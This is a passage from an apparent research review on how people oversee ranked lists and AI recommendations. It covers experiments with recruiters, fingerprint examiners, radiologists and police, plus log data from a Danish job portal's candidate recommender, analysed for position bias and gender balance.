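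Malin and colleagues randomised the instructions. One group got only basic information about the dashboard. Another group also read that they were legally responsible for their selection and would have to justify it afterwards, a requirement the researchers later waived. A third group read a warning that the system could make errors. The researchers expected both reminders to change how strongly searching evenly was linked to good selection, but neither did.

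This null result is narrow. The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on anything, but people who read the warning about errors opened about 14 more detail pages and scored 0.054 higher on selection quality, or about one fewer wrong choice in every four shortlists. When the analysis controlled for the number of detail pages, the difference in quality shrank to 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant, which fits with the warning having helped by making people read more.

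The warning is the closest thing to distrust in this experiment, and it seems to have had a small benefit. But the analysis excluded everyone who opened nothing, so it cannot show whether a warning gets them to start checking. It also had no measure of participants' trust in the ranking. A student who has just read a warning may react differently from a recruiter who has had doubts for two years and still has 20 messages to send.

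### Lists of 10 or 20 and shortlists of one or three

Fabris, Rus and colleagues varied more features of the task in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2025). They recruited 142 people in Europe through an online platform and asked each to fill ten jobs, with 20 fictional candidates for each job. Other online workers, who did not see names, employers or universities, had rated how well each profile suited the job, and the researchers used these ratings to order the lists.

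Some participants saw 10 candidates per job and others 20, and they had to shortlist either one or three. In half of the settings, the page showed full profiles straight away, and in the other half participants had to click to see them. Some participants read that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants, while others read nothing about where the list came from.

The researchers measured position bias by the average position of the chosen candidates, on a scale from 0 (top of the list) to 1 (bottom), and by the probability that a chosen candidate came from the bottom half. That probability would be 50% if position and everything related to it made no difference.

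| Feature | Setting | Average position (0 = top, 1 = bottom) | Chosen from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' suitability | Similar | 0.34 | 31% |
| | Varied | 0.25 | 18% |
| Profile details | Shown at once | 0.31 | 27% |
| | Shown on click | 0.29 | 22% |
| List length | 10 | 0.32 | 26% |
| | 20 | 0.28 | 23% |
| Shortlist length | 3 | 0.31 | 26% |
| | 1 | 0.28 | 23% |
| AI mentioned | No | 0.30 | 25% |
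| | Yes | 0.29 | 24% |

The largest difference is the hardest to interpret because, when candidates varied in suitability, the better ones tended to be near the top. A careful reader should have chosen more of them, so the 18% figure partly reflects good judgement. The jobs with similar candidates give a better test, because the researchers had designed all 20 profiles to be equally suitable. Participants still made only 31% of their choices from the bottom half, so a candidate in the top half was more than twice as likely to be chosen. Even here, the order may have reflected small differences in the ratings.

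Showing full profiles at once raised the share of chosen candidates who came from the bottom half of the list from 22% to 27%. The researchers had expected the opposite, since longer profiles mean more scrolling. Having to click seems to discourage people more than having to scroll. This suggests that position bias comes partly from the effort of reading, as in the hotel data. Fabris and colleagues report which candidates people chose but not which profiles they read, so they cannot say how much of the bias arose before reading and how much during it.

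List length and shortlist length had small effects, which were statistically significant for average position but not quite for the share from the bottom half. The direction of these effects makes sense if people stop once they have enough good candidates.

Mentioning AI made no significant difference to how strongly people favoured the top of the list. This is weak evidence against the view that position bias comes mainly from trust in algorithms. Participants who read nothing about AI may still have assumed that something had sorted the list, and nobody asked participants whether they trusted the order.

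### Why equal visibility did not lead to equal shortlisting

Much research on fair ranking tries to give different groups of candidates equal exposure, meaning that their members appear in equally visible positions overall. Researchers hope that the groups will then be shortlisted at equal rates. Fabris and colleagues tested this by giving candidates European or non-European names and rotating three kinds of order. One followed the suitability ratings, one favoured Europeans, and one favoured non-Europeans.

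Ranking candidates by suitability gave Europeans and non-Europeans nearly equal exposure, but non-Europeans were 12% less likely to be shortlisted. This gap grew to 22% when the order favoured Europeans. When the order favoured non-Europeans by the same amount, the gap almost disappeared but did not reverse.

The position-based model helps explain this, because equal exposure equalises the chance of being read but not the chance of being accepted once read. If readers are less willing to accept one group, that group needs better positions to be accepted at the same rate as the others.

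Names alone do not seem to have caused the gap. Non-European candidates with European employers and universities had an 18% chance of being shortlisted, about the same as the 17% for Europeans. For candidates who had worked and studied abroad, the chance was 12%. Their profiles also used less common words for the same experience, and raters who could not see names or employers scored them slightly lower, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 3.28, so some of the disadvantage may come from wording. The payroll recruiter's candidate whose job title is office assistant has a similar problem, and moving her up the list would not solve it if the reader also went by keywords.

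Position and origin may also reinforce each other. Fabris and colleagues suggest that people with little time study a profile only if they expect it to be worthwhile, and that a low rank and an unfamiliar background both make them expect less. In the tasks with strong position bias, Europeans had a 41% advantage when the order favoured them, and the groups were about equal when the order was reversed. In tasks with weak position bias, the gap was 4% or less with either order. The researchers used crude orderings that moved one group sharply up the list, so subtler methods may have different effects.

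### What twelve recruiters said while choosing

The online participants may have known little about hiring, so Fabris and colleagues also held half-hour sessions with 12 people who had recruited before. Their experience ranged from a few hiring processes to more than 1,000. These participants thought aloud while choosing one candidate from each list of ten, and then answered questions.

Most recruiters read the list from top to bottom, while two also worked upwards from the bottom. Some used an early strong candidate as the standard for the rest, replacing that candidate if they found a better one. Candidates at the top therefore affect how the recruiter judges everyone below them, even if the recruiter reads the whole list. The sessions do not show how often this comparison changed a decision.

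Four recruiters expected the ranking and the candidates' backgrounds to have no effect on their choice. One said he would have to go through all the profiles, whatever their position. Five thought that recruiters would look more closely at the top of the ranking because time and attention are limited. One of these five described the stopping rule from the previous section almost exactly, saying that under time pressure "the first person you see that fits the requirements" would be fine.

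The software sorted the list by an overall suitability rating, but most participants assumed it had used years of experience or number of matching skills. Such mistakes can affect how well someone checks a list. A recruiter who wants an experienced candidate and wrongly believes the list runs from most to least experienced has a seemingly good reason to stop early.

The sessions help us understand how recruiters work, but they don't test whether the four who expected to ignore the ranking did so. To test that, the researchers would have had to give them the same candidates in different orders and compare their choices. The recruiters had also come through a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they had probably thought about these problems more than most of their colleagues.

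### Fingerprint examiners at work

An older experiment tested professionals in their normal work without their knowledge. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database and return a ranked list of similar prints. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, mixed thousands of altered lists into the casework of 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court.

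The researchers used 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and lists of 10 or 20 candidates. For the same print, some examiners had the true match in first place, others in second or third, and others at or near the bottom. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework.

Examiners' mistakes about the true match, including ruling it out and calling the comparison inconclusive, depended on its position in the list, especially when they spent less time on the comparison. List order also contributed to false matches. When examiners declared one, they were more likely to have picked a print from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Changing the similarity scores next to the true matches had no such effect.

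This is the strongest evidence here that professional experience does not remove the influence of order. Dror and Wertheim also quote a saying from the examiners' field, "Latent examiners make idents, not AFIS", meaning that people, not the search system, make identifications. But an examiner can believe this without distrusting the ranking, and the researchers could not ask about the ranking beforehand without revealing the study.

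It is less clear whether position changed how the examiners judged a print or only how much attention they gave it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners in the fingerprint study spent more time on whichever print came first. False matches at the top of the list could mean that examiners judged those prints too generously, or that some found a plausible print early and then paid less attention to the rest.

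Their own experiment makes it easier to see an effect on judgement, because participants had to rate every candidate. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber and three possible matches from a facial recognition system. They shuffled the faces, but the first always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the first face 4.21 for similarity to the robber, the second 3.58 and the third 3.20. But they picked the three about equally often when they had to say who had committed the robbery.

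A high score or first place in the list can thus make a face look more similar without changing the final choice. The experiment cannot show which of the two mattered, because the highest score always came first. The participants were also members of the public, and most did badly on an attention check.

These experiments do not establish what effect distrust has. Pan and colleagues inferred trust from where students looked and clicked, but this method would count a student who distrusted the ranking and still started at the top as trusting it. The dashboard experiment used a warning and the shortlisting experiment used an AI label to change what people read about a system, but neither measured what people thought of it.

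A better test would measure recruiters' distrust first and then vary the order. The field experiment in *Better Together* (2025) could serve as a starting point. The researchers randomly divided 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs into two groups, and recruiters saw reports from AI interviews for only one group. The hiring managers who later interviewed the shortlisted applicants did not know which group each came from. The experiment varied the information recruiters saw, not the order of the applicants, but a firm could use the same method to give some recruiters a ranked list and others a shuffled one. If the firm also recorded which files recruiters opened, it could see whether the sceptics read further down the list or only rejected more of the applicants they read about.

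## Experiments on advice that people say they distrust

A few experiments ask participants what they think of a system's advice and also record whether they follow it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) did this with 528 Americans from an online platform, who screened CVs for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. In most rounds, they also saw which candidates an AI recommended.

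Four of the five candidates were about equally well qualified. Two of these had names and club memberships suggesting that they were White, and the other two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the AI never recommended him. Participants who avoided him had to choose three of the other four, so they always picked two from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often they picked two White candidates.

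The researchers simulated the AI. Participants got no advice in the first round. In the next three rounds, they saw balanced, moderately biased and strongly biased advice, in random order. The moderate bias matched the average bias of three real language models on a similar task. The strongly biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For some participants, this bias fitted American stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status jobs. Other participants saw the reverse.

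The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| Advice | White share of the AI's recommendations | How often participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strong bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Strong bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

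Participants had no clear preference of their own, but when the AI's recommendations were strongly biased in either direction, they followed them about 90% of the time, dropping people the AI had not recommended. For low-status jobs, they did so about 85% of the time.

### People who called the advice poor or unimportant

After the screening, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations on three-point scales. Those who rated the quality as poor were still influenced. When the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Wilson and colleagues plot this as a difference in probability, so the drop is probably 44.6 percentage points. The drop among all participants was 40 points, so a low opinion of the advice seems not to have reduced its influence here.

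The results for people who called the recommendations unimportant are less consistent. Strong bias changed their choices by only 4% on average when it fitted stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against stereotypes. In the second case, they followed the AI about as closely as people who considered it important, yet said afterwards that it had not mattered. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias in the familiar direction is easier to notice. If so, these participants resisted a bias they already knew about but missed the opposite one. However, each participant saw bias in only one direction, so the two figures come from different people.

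These results are exploratory. The researchers tested several possible influences on people's choices, including hiring experience, and kept those that improved the fit of their statistical model. Participants gave their ratings at the end, and one rating covered three rounds of advice of varying quality. Someone who has just ignored a recommendation has a reason to call it unimportant, so the ratings may partly reflect what people did rather than what they believed while choosing.

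Participants also lost little by following the AI, because the four main candidates were about equally good. A participant who thought little of the AI could use its advice as a tie-breaker without picking a weaker person. Each choice was defensible, and the discrimination shows only across many choices. The experiment therefore does not show whether doubters would accept a clearly worse candidate. The analysis also leaves out 345 of the original 2,300 screenings because participants chose the unqualified candidate. Most of these participants were probably not paying attention, but in the rounds with advice, their choice also went against the AI's recommendation.

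Wilson and colleagues tested an implicit association test as a possible remedy. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Participants who took it before screening CVs made choices that were up to 13% less stereotypical than those of participants who took it afterwards. The overall interaction was statistically significant, but no single comparison between groups was, and people's scores on the test did not predict their choices. Any benefit may therefore have come from being reminded of stereotypes. The researchers do not show that taking the test made people better at judging the AI's advice.

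The participants were not professionals, and they saw labels on five candidates rather than a long ranked list. Earlier experiments with professionals address some of these gaps.

### Recruiters who trusted a human adviser more

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested 694 people in France whose jobs included screening applications. About half had done so for three years or more. Each participant read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two short CVs, one of which fitted the job much better.

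The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group got no advice. Two got advice from the head of a recruitment agency, and two got advice from software made by a fictional start-up. For each source, one group got correct advice and the other got wrong advice, which recommended the weaker candidate.

Recruiters trusted the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, and this was also true when the advice was wrong. But wrong advice from the software affected their choices more:

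- **No advice:** 35.8% ranked the weaker candidate first.
- **Wrong advice from the expert:** 40% did.
- **Wrong advice from the software:** 55.4% did.

About 64% of recruiters chose the better candidate without advice, but only about 45% did when the software gave wrong advice. If the wrong advice led nobody to switch to the better candidate, it caused roughly three in ten of the recruiters who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly.

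The software's correct advice did not make up for the harm done by its wrong advice. On a ten-point scale, recruiters without advice scored the better candidate an average of 0.54 points higher than the weaker one. Correct advice widened this gap by a statistically insignificant 0.09 points, while wrong advice shifted scores by 0.74 points in the weaker candidate's favor, enough to put that candidate slightly ahead.

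Calling these recruiters distrustful would be an exaggeration, though, because they rated the software's advice only a little less trustworthy than the human expert's. They gave it about 6.6 out of nine when it was right and 6.5 when it was wrong, which suggests that many did not notice the error. The experiment shows that people can trust one adviser less than another and still follow it more, but it does not show what recruiters do with software they consider hopeless.

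Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also hesitate to call the result automation bias. More than a third of recruiters picked the weaker candidate without any advice, so the choice was harder than it looks. Some participants may have assumed that the software had detected something in the CV that they had missed. A recruiter who reasons this way has weighed the information but overestimated the software, rather than neglecting to look at the information.

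The researchers then looked for traits that predicted accepting the software's wrong advice. Conscientious recruiters accepted it less often, and more experienced recruiters accepted it more often. The best predictor was believing that one's own assessment was better than the software's, and recruiters who believed this accepted the wrong advice more often. Trust in the recommendation was not a statistically significant predictor. This analysis is exploratory and covers only a small part of the sample, so the individual results may not hold up. But they don't support the idea that an experienced recruiter who thinks she is better than the software will catch its mistakes.

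### Radiologists who rated AI advice lower

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated people's opinion of the source from the quality of the advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often see such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

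Radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final diagnosis in either group. Wrong advice had a large effect on accuracy whatever its label, and radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong.

In the same data, radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice that was wrong, and this difference was about twice as large as the one caused by the AI label. In both groups, physicians were less confident in their diagnosis when it was incorrect. Their doubts about particular pieces of advice were therefore some indication of errors, but their doubts about AI in general could not be, because the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Even when physicians doubted a particular piece of advice, the doubt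 was often too weak to change their diagnosis.

The researchers consider other explanations. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or radiologists may have rated the AI lower because they thought it was expected of them. The experiment took place online, without real patients, and most of the radiologists were under 35. Participants also saw the advice before they could form their own opinion, whereas physicians in a hospital usually look at the images themselves before asking a colleague.

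About 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and about 28% gave a wrong one in both. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that some physicians are consistently critical and others consistently susceptible, but two cases are too few to show this. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, a quarter would get both cases right and a quarter would get both wrong, which is close to the actual result. To identify good overseers, an employer would have to test them on many more cases with wrong advice.

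### Recruiters who knew how often the AI was wrong

A rating taken during or after a task cannot show what distrust causes. Dell'Acqua's undated working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, comes closer because he randomly assigned recruiters to better or worse software and told them how accurate it was. He hired 181 professional recruiters, most of them in the United States, through a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

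Each recruiter decided, one application at a time, whether 44 applicants for a software engineering job were good enough at mathematics for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters learned whether they had been right on the first 12 applications, and the remaining 32 counted. One group had no AI, and the others had AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time.

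The table combines the averages for the group without AI with the estimated effects of each kind of software, adjusted for recruiters' backgrounds.

| Software | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

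Recruiters whose software was 75% accurate spent about 50% more time on each application than those without AI, but recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did not. Dell'Acqua concludes that very good software makes people less attentive, so a firm may get better decisions with worse software.

The first part of this conclusion has better support than the second. The share of right decisions did not differ significantly between the groups with 75% and 85% software. The groups differed only on a ten-point measure that also counts recruiters' confidence, and that difference was borderline. Neither group did better than its software would have done alone, and the group with the 85% software did considerably worse.

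Recruiters also did not clearly read more in the extra time. They had to click to reveal each part of an application, such as the applicant's education. They made about eight clicks per application without AI and less than one more with the 75% software, a difference that was not statistically significant. They seem to have thought for longer about much the same information. That could help them notice a bad recommendation, but it doesn't suggest that doubt would make them open more files.

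Doubt also led recruiters to reject correct recommendations. The weaker software was right about 75 times in 100, but recruiters followed only 53 of every 100 recommendations, so they must have rejected at least 22 correct ones. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 85% software rejected at least 11 correct ones per 100. Even recruiters with perfect software, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, wrongly overrode it in about 15% of cases.

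More experienced recruiters gained more from the 75%-accurate software than less experienced ones, and gained less from the perfect software. This makes sense if the experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement in both cases, although the groups were small. The experiment also varied expectations and accuracy together, since the recruiters who expected more errors did get more. A cleaner test of distrust would give everyone the same software and vary only what they read about it.

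### A model in which distrust always helps

Dell’Acqua also offers the clearest theoretical argument that distrust protects decisions. In his model, a recruiter sees a signal from the software and works out P, the probability that the candidate is good. She can then follow the software at no cost, or check the candidate herself at a cost C. Checking always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1, so she checks only if

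C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If the software's signal makes a recruiter 95% sure that a candidate is good, checking isn't worth the effort and she accepts. A recruiter who underrates the software might be only 80% sure after the same signal, so she checks and finds any mistake. In this model, algorithm aversion leads to more checking and never to a worse decision.

The result depends on the assumption that checking always works. Dell'Acqua points out that this excludes cases where the software is more accurate than the person and an overconfident person overrides it. The recruiters in his experiment were right 72% of the time without AI, so one who replaces the judgement of 85% accurate software with her own will on average make the decision worse. She can improve on the software's judgement only if her check adds information to the software's signal and she combines the two sensibly.

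The model is still useful because it shows that distrust can help only if it leads to a good check. A recruiter who distrusts the ranking but has no time to open another file has a very high C, so her distrust may not change what she does.

### Police officers and advice that fits their judgement

Some professionals appear to weigh advice against their own knowledge. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of software that predicts escape routes. Officers read about up to three crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing). For each crime, they chose between two places to intercept the suspects, after the software had recommended one of the places.

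In earlier interviews, other officers had explained which place they would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually flee in fast cars by motorway, so the place near the motorway matched professional judgement. The researchers randomly varied whether the software recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason.

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale when it matched what the profession expected. Giving a reason had no significant effect. Officers were modestly more likely to follow a recommendation they trusted more. One extra point of trust raised the odds of following by about 28%, which would turn a 50% chance into 56%.

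Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not follow software blindly and can correct some of its faults. But they add that officers will not correct an error that agrees with their own bias, and may not accept a fairer system's advice because it will often look wrong to them.

The experiment can't show how many errors officers would correct, because neither place was the right answer. It also doesn't measure reliance well, because an officer who goes to the motorway when the software recommends it might have gone there anyway. The researchers included a group without advice, which could have shown how often officers choose the motorway on their own, but left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their registered hypotheses.

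Selten and colleagues discuss earlier experiments that had similar results. In one, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they showed no sign of automation bias. In a second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority with a bad reputation. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The experiments show that people can be selective about which advice they follow without being accurate, but they do not establish that experienced officials behave the same way.

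*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing software on retired police officers and members of the public. Combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations brought participants' trust into line with how trustworthy the software was.

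### Why disagreement is a poor test for error

The recruiters in France and the police officers in the Netherlands seem to have behaved in opposite ways, but their tasks differed. The recruiters had to compare two unfamiliar CVs, and many got the answer wrong even without advice. The police officers had a strong expectation about where suspects would go. People can resist advice more easily when they already have an answer, whether or not it is right.

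When a professional checks a recommendation against her own knowledge, she learns whether she agrees with it, but not whether it is wrong. Suppose the software judges 80 of 100 candidates correctly, and the payroll recruiter would judge 75 correctly on her own. She can notice fewer of the software's errors if she tends to make the same mistakes. The table shows two invented cases, one where their mistakes are unrelated and one where they overlap.

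| Out of 100 candidates | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 67 |
| Software right, recruiter wrong | 20 | 13 |
| Software wrong, recruiter right | 15 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |

If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she disagrees with it 35 times and is right in 15 of them. If their mistakes overlap, she disagrees 21 times and is right in eight. In both cases, she gets 75 candidates right if she overrides the software whenever she disagrees, and 80 if she always follows it.

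As in the signal detection model, general distrust makes the recruiter override the ranking more often without helping her choose which disagreements to act on. It also does little about cases in which she and the software are both wrong, because the ranking looks right to her. These shared errors are likely when engineers train the software on recruiters' past decisions, or when the software and the recruiter both judge people by their job titles.

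A recruiter who overrides the ranking is more likely to be right when she has new evidence, such as from a phone call, than when she only has a different impression of the same CV. A firm could ask recruiters to record which reason they had for each override, and later compare how often each kind was right.

In all of these experiments, participants were given the relevant CV, X-ray or map and only had to judge the advice that came with it. But the payroll recruiter has to reach a file in the ranking before she can disagree with its position.

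## Logs from recruiters who used or skipped a candidate recommender

In most of the experiments, participants could reject a recommendation but could not look for alternatives elsewhere. Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex can skip their ranked list and search for candidates by hand. The company's software logs their actions, and the logs show how professionals treat a ranking they can ignore.

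### From manual search to a list of 100

Before the list existed, Bogers and Kaya watched five of these recruiters over Zoom as they worked and asked them to explain what they were doing (*An Exploration of the Information Seeking Behavior of Recruiters*, 2021). The recruiters had 2.5 to 20 years of experience. They typed keywords, job titles and places into a search engine, narrowed the results with filters such as education and salary, and ticked the candidates they wanted to contact. They had at most an hour for a basic order and three to four hours for a full one.

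At that time, each session opened with an automatic search for people in the right place and industry. *Towards Comparing Recommendation to Multiple-Query Search Sessions for Talent Search*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kaya and Bogers, describes this first page of results as imprecise but useful for judging how hard a job would be to fill. Kaya and Bogers planned to replace it with recommended candidates and leave the later searches unchanged to preserve the recruiters' autonomy.

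Jobindex introduced the recommender in 2023. Recruiters who pick a job from the queue now see a list of 100 recommended CVs. The developers chose that length because it was close to the number recruiters had typically viewed per job. Recruiters can contact people from the list, skip it, or look at part of it and move on. They can then search the full database of more than 180,000 CVs. Their target is to contact 15 to 25 people, depending on the job. The software hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

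### Who skipped the list

The first study of the recommender in use covered 17 months and 41,390 jobs. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI slowed adoption at first. Over time, combining the recommender's list with manual search showed "considerable promise" for many kinds of jobs and recruiters.

The 2026 study by Kaya and Bogers covers April 2023 to July 2025. It probably includes many of the same jobs, so the two studies are not independent evidence. After the researchers removed jobs that several recruiters had shared, 58,765 were left. Recruiters checked at least part of the list for 37,070 of them (63%) and skipped it for 21,695 (37%).

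Skipping the list is the most thorough way to act on distrust, since the ranking then has no direct effect on who gets a message. But skipping doesn't prove distrust. Recruiters decided job by job whether to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. Our payroll recruiter might skip the list for payroll jobs, where she knows the local candidates, and check it when she has to find an engineer. She would then be doubting the recommender for one kind of job, perhaps with good reason, rather than rejecting algorithms in general. She might also skip the list because she has always started with her own search.

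### Measuring the gender balance

Kaya and Bogers wanted to know which way of working gave women and men the most equal chance of being contacted. They used the conditional demographic parity (CDP) ratio:

CDP ratio = P(selected | woman in Q) ÷ P(selected | man in Q)

Q is the pool of people under consideration. A ratio of 1 means women and men are equally likely to be selected, and a lower ratio means women are less likely to be selected than men. Suppose 40,000 women and 50,000 men have their CVs online, and recruiters contact 320 of the women and 500 of the men. The chance of being contacted is 0.8% for women and 1% for men, so the ratio is 0.8. An American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as unacceptable, though the researchers use the rule only as an illustration.

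The researchers calculated the ratio for each month and averaged the 27 results. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, so the researchers inferred missing genders from first names. The trends were the same when they included only people who had stated their gender.

| Candidates | Jobs included | Mean CDP ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommended | All | 0.642 |
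| Top recommendations, as if contacted automatically | All | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the list | Checked | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search alone | Skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the list or through later search | Checked | 0.854 |
| Contacted through manual search after the list | Checked | 0.876 |

The second row is hypothetical. For each job, the researchers took as many names from the top of the list as the recruiter had contacted, to show what would have happened if the software had sent the messages itself.

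The table also allows a rough estimate of how much recruiters relied on the list when they checked it. The combined ratio of 0.854 is a mixture of 0.791 for people from the list and 0.876 for people from later searches, so about a quarter of the people contacted must have come from the list. With about 23 messages per job, that is around six people. Recruiters found the others by hand, even after looking at the recommendations.

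### Did recruiters correct the software?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight can reduce the software's bias, and that recruiters and software together are "more than the sum of its parts". The claim about bias is better supported.

The best evidence for the first comes from the list. In the jobs where recruiters checked it, the top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Both figures come from the same jobs, so the recruiters' choice of jobs cannot explain the difference.

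It is less clear why the balance improved, since recruiters could not see anyone's gender. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, and the text of a CV can contain hints of gender. A simpler possibility is that the software underrates women. The women who still make the list would then tend to be stronger than the men ranked beside them, so a recruiter who looks only at qualifications would choose more of the women, correcting some of the software's errors without knowing that it is biased.

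The claim about the combination depends on comparing jobs where recruiters checked the list with jobs where they skipped it. The combined ratio was 0.854 in checked jobs and 0.813 in skipped jobs, a difference of 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the difference between skipped jobs and manual search after the list.) But recruiters chose which jobs to check, and the software's lists for those jobs were already more balanced. The top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 in checked jobs and 0.699 across all jobs. Recruiters checked the list for 63% of jobs, so the ratio in skipped jobs must have been about 0.68.

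| | Checked jobs | Skipped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Top recommendations, as if contacted automatically | 0.710 | about 0.68 |
| People whom recruiters contacted | 0.854 | 0.813 |
| Difference | 0.14 | about 0.13 |

Relative to these starting points, recruiters improved the balance by almost the same amount whether they checked the list or not. Relative to the full list of 100 instead of the top, the improvement is about 0.20 in both groups. These estimates are rough because they come from monthly averages, and the difference between the jobs might not carry over fully to the people contacted. Still, most of the apparent benefit of checking the list could be due to the choice of jobs.

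### Searching after seeing the list

Manual searches made after recruiters viewed the list had the highest ratio, 0.876. Kaya and Bogers think that looking at the recommendations may have inspired or influenced these searches. But some of the advantage over jobs where recruiters skipped the recommender comes from how Kaya and Bogers divided the sessions. The 0.876 leaves out the people contacted from the list, who lower the combined ratio, while the 0.813 for skipped jobs covers everyone contacted.

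The logs also record the earlier steps of the search. They distinguish between CVs a recruiter viewed as a short summary in the results, CVs she clicked on for details, and people she contacted.

| | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Manual search after the list | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Manual search, list skipped | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |

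The researchers point out that the balance improves as recruiters look at candidates more closely. But between viewing and contacting, it improved by nearly the same amount in both kinds of manual search, 0.122 after the list and 0.126 without it. Recruiters who had seen the list had a higher proportion of women in their search results to begin with, but did not choose more evenly from those results.

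One explanation is that the recommendations gave recruiters ideas for better searches, such as a job title they would not have thought of. Another is that the recruiters who used the list were filling different jobs. The logs contain the search terms, so the researchers could compare what recruiters typed for similar jobs with and without the list. Jobindex could also hide the list for a random sample of jobs, so that recruiters' choices about when to use it would not affect the comparison.

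The change over time is ambiguous for a similar reason. The ratio rose in checked jobs over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this was because recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But it also rose for recommendations that recruiters had not yet touched, although nobody had retrained the model. A change in whose CVs were online, or in which jobs recruiters chose to check, could have raised all the figures.

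Recruiters correct omission errors through manual search, even if it does not improve the gender balance. An estimated three quarters of contacts came from manual search, which suggests that Jobindex's recruiters do this often.

The published figures do not show how many omissions recruiters corrected, since a CV found through manual search may also have been on the recommended list. Suppose the payroll recruiter searches for "payroll" and finds the woman the software had ranked 64th. The recruiter has made up for a low rank rather than an omission. To separate the two cases, an analyst would have to check whether each person contacted through manual search was on the list, and at what rank.

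The 2026 paper also doesn't report the ranks of the people recruiters contacted from the list. Recruiters probably viewed many CVs from below the top recommendations, though the evidence is indirect. The CVs they viewed on the list had a ratio of 0.650, close to the 0.659 for the full lists in those jobs and lower than the 0.710 for the top recommendations. Most recruiters may not have read that far, because a minority who went through all 100 names would account for a large share of the views.

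### Errors that the ratio misses

A more equal gender balance does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. A recruiter who replaces a suitable man with an unsuitable woman raises the share of women but makes two errors. A recruiter could also contact women and men at the same rate and still miss the best person for every job.

How well the ratio measures fairness depends on the choice of Q. Ideally, Q would contain only people qualified for the job, but in the main analysis it contains everyone with a CV online that month. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses, recruiters who treated every qualified applicant fairly could still produce a ratio below 1. Parity would then be the wrong target, so moving closer to it may not be an improvement.

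Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio within 87 job categories, using only that category's CVs as the pool. In 13 of them, women were overrepresented among the people contacted. The ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications, 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. It was 0.73 in childcare, where women's CVs made up 63.7% of the pool, but 1.39 in executive management, where men's made up 75.3%. The overall ratio can therefore be near 1 even when there are large imbalances in opposite directions across categories. The researchers did not compare checked and skipped jobs within each category, where the two groups would have been more alike.

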